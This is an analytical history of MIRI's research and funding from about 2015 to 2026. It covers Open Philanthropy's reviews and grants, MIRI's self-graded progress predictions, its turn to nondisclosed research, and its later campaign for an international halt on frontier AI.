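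Bourgon's figures support his view that existing donors gave later, rather than new ones arriving at the last moment. Donors from 2015 together gave 89% as much money as they had before, compared with an average of 46% for a sample of American charities. Some donors may have acted on public recommendations, including those of Nick Beckstead and Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy, who had led the most critical assessment MIRI received that year.

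### Open Philanthropy's assessment

When Open Philanthropy considered funding MIRI in 2016, its staff found the research hard to judge because it fitted no established academic field. They asked MIRI for five results from the previous 18 months that it considered especially noteworthy, preferably by newer staff. One was Fallenstein and Kumar's paper on the proof-checking system HOL. The other four concerned logical uncertainty: *Inductive Coherence*, *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, an unfinished draft by Kosoy, and logical induction.

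Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers were Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, and two of them reviewed each of the four written papers. Seven computer science professors and one graduate student acted as outside reviewers. Logical induction got no outside review because MIRI had not yet written it up and wanted to keep it confidential, but Dewey and Christiano reviewed a presentation of it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and how it might make AI safer.

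The reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". They had mixed views of Kosoy's draft and made a clear exception for the HOL paper, which its outside reviewer considered technically impressive and something relatively few computer scientists could have done. According to Open Philanthropy, the advisers thought the total output was what one might expect from an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student in one to three years, and that a supervised student would have produced substantially more.

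Most of the advisers also did not think that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial to reducing the risks of AI. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Christiano, who had thought about these questions the longest, was the most optimistic.

Open Philanthropy granted MIRI $500,000 for one year. It had considered $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. It made the grant despite its "strong reservations" because it was unsure of its own judgement and valued MIRI's early work explaining the problem of aligning AI with human values. It also thought MIRI brought more people and more varied ideas into a small field, and that the new machine learning agenda might produce better research.

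The reviewers' ranking was almost the reverse of MIRI's. The paper they admired came from Vingean reflection, where MIRI had graded its progress in 2015 as modest. The others came from logical uncertainty, where MIRI had graded its progress as sizable.

The outside reviewers and MIRI may have been measuring different things. The reviewers judged each paper separately, on its argument, novelty, difficulty and importance. MIRI graded progress on its own agenda, where two unremarkable papers might matter because of how they fitted together. But the advisers also considered whether the agenda was worth pursuing, which MIRI's grades could not measure.

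### MIRI's reply and the second grant

In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) accepted much of the criticism. He agreed that neither *Inductive Coherence* nor the paper on delays was "particularly compelling on its own". He thought the interesting part was the apparent clash between their methods, which had led to logical induction. He had counted the two papers as one result in his list of five. Open Philanthropy counted them separately, which left out a game theory paper that he thought would impress reviewers more than the HOL paper or Kosoy's draft.

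Soares had also written down predictions before the reviews, at Beckstead's request. For the four written papers, he gave these chances of each kind of response from outside reviewers:

| Paper | Bad | Middling | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* (delays) | 35% | 57% | 8% |
| Kosoy's draft | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| HOL paper | 25% | 65% | 10% |

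He was right that the response would be generally cool but wrong about which paper would do best. The HOL paper did, though he had given it only a 10% chance of a good review. It had just one outside reviewer, so luck may have played a part. He had also written that he would be "quite surprised" by serious technical objections, but one reviewer found several problems in the main proof of the paper on delays. Soares admitted that the proof was "a bit lax", and Taylor published clarifications to show that it held.

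Yudkowsky argued before the reviews that impressive mathematics was the wrong thing to look for. The ideas that eventually made AI safe would probably be simple, he wrote, and a difficult proof was a sign that MIRI was still "flailing around". This may be true, but it makes MIRI's progress very hard to check from outside. MIRI had told Open Philanthropy that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. If so, the poor reviews are weak evidence against the research, but outsiders have little evidence for it except MIRI's own opinion.

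Soares thought two deeper disagreements explained most of the difference in priorities. He expected aligning a very capable AI to be much harder without a principled understanding of how it reasons. He also thought basic research had a better chance of changing which kind of advanced AI people build first.

When it announced the grant, MIRI (2016) described the reviews as "generally negative" and most of the criticisms as reasonable. It remained more confident than the reviewers that the earlier papers had been steps in the right direction, because they had led directly to logical induction. That was a fair point, but few people outside MIRI could judge it then because the result was still unpublished.

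In July 2017 Dewey explained his own doubts in an essay, *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*. "Highly reliable agent design" was MIRI's name for the research that Open Philanthropy had reviewed. Dewey thought this work was fairly unlikely to apply to the AI systems people would build, and he noted that few AI researchers supported it. He thought highly of MIRI's staff but considered it more promising to train AI systems to reason as people do.

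Later that year, Open Philanthropy granted MIRI $3.75 million over three years, more in total than the $3 million over two years it had decided against giving in 2016. The main reason was a "very positive review" of logical induction by a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in the field. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with comparable credentials who was so enthusiastic about MIRI's research. It had also made more grants in AI safety by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a strong endorsement.

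The funder was still sceptical of the research because of most of its advisers' opinions and arguments. It had become more confident only that the work had a "nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable. One favourable review is enough to support that claim, and it is better evidence for MIRI's high grade for logical induction than for the agenda as a whole. The review also makes the time MIRI spent on papers in 2016 look less like an error, because the reviewer presumably needed a written result to judge.

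## The review of 2017: record income, withheld research and regrouped scores

Open Philanthropy's second grant helped make 2017 MIRI's best year for income up to then. In the same year, MIRI began to keep much of its research private. Bourgon's review came out in late 2018, and he apologised for the delay. One of the main reasons, according to MIRI (2018), was that a list of the year's activities would have been much less informative without an account of the new research, which MIRI had only just published. Bourgon planned to release the next review in the first quarter of 2019, but it appeared on 31 May.

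### Income and spending

MIRI raised $5,849,500 in 2017, more than two and a half times its 2016 total. About 42% of this was cryptocurrency, which was booming at the time. An anonymous donor gave $1.01 million in ether, Ethereum's currency, and Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin gave $764,970. Open Philanthropy paid the first $1.25 million of its three-year grant.

Bourgon called the year an outlier, but the cryptocurrency boom explains only part of the growth. Without cryptocurrency donations, MIRI would still have raised about $3.4 million, about 50% more than in 2016. Open Philanthropy's larger payment accounts for about two-thirds of that increase. The number of donors also grew by 38%, to 745, and income fell by only 12% in 2018.

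MIRI spent just under $2.1 million in 2017. Bourgon judged its forecasts "fairly accurate" and cited two of them, $2–2.2 million from the 2016 fundraiser and $2.1–2.5 million from the following April. He did not mention the estimate of roughly $1.9 million in MIRI's December 2017 fundraising post (MIRI, 2017), which was almost $200,000 too low with only a month to go.

Income exceeded spending by about $3.75 million. MIRI planned to grow quickly, adding around ten research staff over two years, most of them software engineers.

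### The retreat from the machine learning agenda

The largest gap between the 2017 budget and actual spending arose because the researchers on the machine learning agenda had moved on to other projects, "on good terms". Taylor, who had led the agenda, was among those who left MIRI.

Bourgon mentioned the departures only in the review's section on finances. In the research section, he wrote that MIRI had reduced its focus on the agenda and had found the work "less obviously tractable" than its other research, though it still considered the problems highly important.

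Bourgon also did not say which came first. Other researchers could learn from MIRI's decision to cut back if it was made because the problems resisted several serious attempts, but if the work stalled because a very small team broke up, nobody had tested the agenda properly.

### The research MIRI kept private

MIRI first kept its new research private as a temporary exception to its usual openness. In April 2017, it announced in *2017 Updates and Strategy* that some exploratory work would stay private at least until late that year, when it would reconsider. MIRI worried that the results might help people build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, before anyone knew how to make it safe. By November 2018, privacy had become the general rule. Under a policy MIRI called "nondisclosed-by-default", staff would publish a result only after deciding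 that there was a good reason to.

MIRI (2018) outlined the work in a long post under Soares's name. Developers train most modern AI systems by gradient descent, which adjusts the numbers inside a network in many small steps so that it makes fewer errors. Nobody designs the finished network, so it is hard to tell how it reaches its answers. MIRI was looking for a different way to build AI systems that would make them transparent and easier to align from the start. It did not expect its methods to compete with existing ones on speed or efficiency.

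The staff also looked for parts of thinking that a program could carry out with full transparency, without returning to the hand-written rules of early AI. They ran experiments on alignment problems they considered deeper than any researchers had yet tried in software. They wrote much of the code in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to type theory. Soares thought good engineers from many backgrounds could contribute, whereas the older research had needed a rare kind of mathematician.

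Soares called the purpose of this research "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a subject without talking nonsense. His example was infinity. The best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about questions such as what happens when you subtract infinity from both sides of "8 plus infinity equals infinity", but a student today can learn concepts that resolve them. He valued logical induction for the same reason, since it gave researchers a theory where they had none a few years earlier.

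His main argument for privacy was that nobody can predict what a new concept will lead to. Some concepts would be harmless to share, like interval arithmetic, which tracks the rounding errors in a calculation and makes computers more reliable but not faster. Others might resemble probability theory, which is not enough by itself to recognise a picture of a cat but was central to the discovery of machine learning. If MIRI published a concept of the second sort, it could speed up the development of dangerous systems.

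Soares also argued that openness was already hindering research, because researchers held back from whole lines of thought when they had not yet worked out whether the results would be safe to share. They reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone agreed to keep the discussion private. This evidence is thin, since it consists of the researchers' own impressions, including his.

Finally, Soares thought outsiders would lose little if MIRI withheld research. He compared MIRI's current results to the physicist Michael Faraday's hundreds of pages of notes on electricity and magnetism, which James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations. Most people, he wrote, could wait for a similarly condensed version of MIRI's work.

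Soares argued that results too confused to be useful could still be too dangerous to publish, because of what others might build on them five or ten years later. He acknowledged that this danger depended on AGI being fairly far off, but in 2017 MIRI's researchers had on average become moderately more confident that it would arrive before 2035. He replied that the staff disagreed about timing and that he did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI came soon.

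He acknowledged that he expected withholding research to have "substantial" drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit and assess researchers, get less feedback from outside, and give donors less to judge it by. MIRI could now accept these drawbacks partly because its record income had made money less scarce.

### What the grades no longer covered

For 2015, Bourgon had graded new results whether or not MIRI had published them, but for 2017 he graded only "public-facing" progress. This excluded research that MIRI did not expect to release in the near future, according to MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018).

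A low grade could therefore mean that researchers had found little, had spent the year on something else, or had found something and kept it private. Readers had no way to check how far the new research had progressed or whether it justified moving people away from the old. They also could not safely compare the grades with those of earlier years.

A donor who surveyed AI safety groups in December 2017 to help other donors choose between them had a similar difficulty. The donor gave credit mainly for finished papers, and by that measure MIRI had done less than in 2016. Several of its papers explained older ideas more clearly. Counting the posts on its research forum would have made 2017 look much more productive. The donor worried that MIRI's work was becoming harder for outsiders to assess, but still made a significant donation to MIRI because hardly anyone else would do this kind of research.

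### How regrouping changed the record

Bourgon also replaced the problem areas of the 2014 agenda with categories that Garrabrant had devised. Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction became "embedded world-models". Vingean reflection, error tolerance and value specification mostly became "robust delegation", the problem of building capable agents that people can trust to carry out a task for them. A new category, "subsystem alignment", covered how to stop parts of an AI system from pursuing goals of their own.

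| Category | Predicted for 2017 | Grade for 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded world-models | Weak-to-modest | Weak-to-modest |
| Decision theory | Modest | Modest |
| Robust delegation | Limited | Modest-to-strong |
| Subsystem alignment | No prediction | No grade |

The high grade for robust delegation came partly from progress on tiling agents. Garrabrant had also distinguished several versions of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. In decision theory, researchers posed and solved a topology problem about agents that model one another.

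The new categories are a sensible way to group the research, but they make MIRI's past predictions look more accurate than they were. MIRI scored each area by its largest result, so each year's merged score is the highest of the three old scores. The 2016 figures, on a scale from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable), illustrate the effect.

| Area | Predicted for 2016 | Result | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction | 5 | 5 | 0 |
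| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Vingean reflection | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Error tolerance | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Value specification | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| *Last three merged as robust delegation* | 3 | 4 | 1 |

The predictions missed by a total of 6 points in the old categories but by 1 point after the merger, because misses in opposite directions offset each other when the categories were combined.

When MIRI introduced the new categories in a March 2018 post, it warned that they made its 2016 predictions look more accurate than they had been, and it also gave the scores in the old categories. Bourgon linked to that post in a footnote but did not repeat the warning or the old scores.

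Bourgon's list also gives the 2016 prediction for embedded world-models as 3, while both earlier posts give it as 5. The discrepancy makes the predictions look worse, and he did not comment on it.

From 2015 to 2017, MIRI's 15 predictions in the old categories were off by a total of 14 points. A guess of "modest" every time would have been off by 17. Two points of that three-point difference come from 2015, when Soares already knew the results. For 2016 and 2017 together, the predictions were off by 10 points and the constant guess by 11.

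MIRI did not calculate any of these totals, and it had cautioned that three "limited" scores do not add up to one "modest". The scale is too rough for a single point to mean much. Still, the record contains little evidence that MIRI could predict where it would make progress. In both 2016 and 2017 it predicted limited progress on Vingean reflection and then graded the result modest-to-strong.

### The last predictions

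Garrabrant made the predictions for 2018 and graded the results.

| Category | Predicted for 2018 | Grade for 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded world-models | Modest | Limited |
| Decision theory | Modest | Weak-to-modest |
| Robust delegation | Weak-to-modest | Limited |
| Subsystem alignment | Weak-to-modest | Weak-to-modest |
| Other | Weak-to-modest | Weak-to-modest |

No category did better than predicted, and none reached "modest". In the review of 2018, MIRI explained that a larger share of the research had stayed private than Garrabrant had expected, and told readers not to treat the grades as a measure of its overall progress. It then stopped registering predictions because it did not know how much of its 2019 work it would disclose.

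Bourgon described progress on the private research as "steady and significant" but much slower than MIRI would have liked, partly because of the usual difficulties of writing software. He gave no grade or results to support this. MIRI had forecast spending of $2.8 million for 2018 but spent just over $3.75 million. Much of the extra went on recruitment and a new office. MIRI had added three research staff since the 2017 fundraiser and now thought it would most likely add six to eight by the end of 2019, rather than ten.

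### What became of the private research

In the 2018 post, Soares wrote that nobody on the team expected the new research "to die soon", but in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) he wrote that it had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work, partly because they thought it was moving too slowly to be ready before AGI arrived. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the project, and others turned to new ideas. MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, about three and a half times as much as in 2017.

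Soares did not know whether the team had carried out the work badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory behind it was wrong. The answer would matter to other researchers, who would have reason to retry the approach if the team had carried it out badly but to avoid it if the theory was wrong. Outsiders could not work out the answer because the update left out the technical details. The update also did not discuss whether secrecy had contributed to the failure by cutting the team off from criticism, one of the drawbacks Soares had predicted.

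MIRI continued to publish some theory and singled out two pieces of work from 2020. Garrabrant's "Cartesian frames" describe agents without assuming a fixed boundary between agent and world. "Infra-Bayesianism", by Kosoy and Alex Appel, covers reasoners whose hypotheses may not include the truth. MIRI cautioned that its public work did not represent its research as a whole.

### From research to a campaign for a halt

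MIRI looked for a better plan over the next two years but did not find a technical one. In early 2024 Bourgon, by then chief executive, announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time. It had also found the public and politicians more receptive than expected after the release of ChatGPT, and it now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. One dissenter argued in the announcement that research was still what MIRI did best.

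This reversed the strategy of 2018, when Soares wrote that MIRI's strength was research and that others should handle outreach. In September 2025 he and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. It reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy in Congress in January 2026, according to a post of the same title by Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) marking the book's first anniversary.

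At the end of 2025 MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years. It aimed to raise $6 million (MIRI 2025) and received about $3.4 million, including a $1.6 million matching grant. It had warned beforehand that it did not know how many of its past funders would support the new work. MIRI had expected to begin 2026 with $10 million in reserve even if the fundraiser raised nothing.

MIRI's budget for 2026 was about $8 million. The largest share, $3.2 million, was for outreach. Another $2.3 million was for "research", which by then mostly meant work on governance, such as a draft international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence. MIRI still supported "a small amount" of technical alignment research.

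By 2026, MIRI was calling for an urgent international pause on frontier AI development and asking people to pledge to march in Washington if 100,000 others did the same. In October it updated a memo on China's willingness to coordinate on AI. MIRI now writes on its history page that its efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency" and that the alignment problem is not on track to be solved in time.
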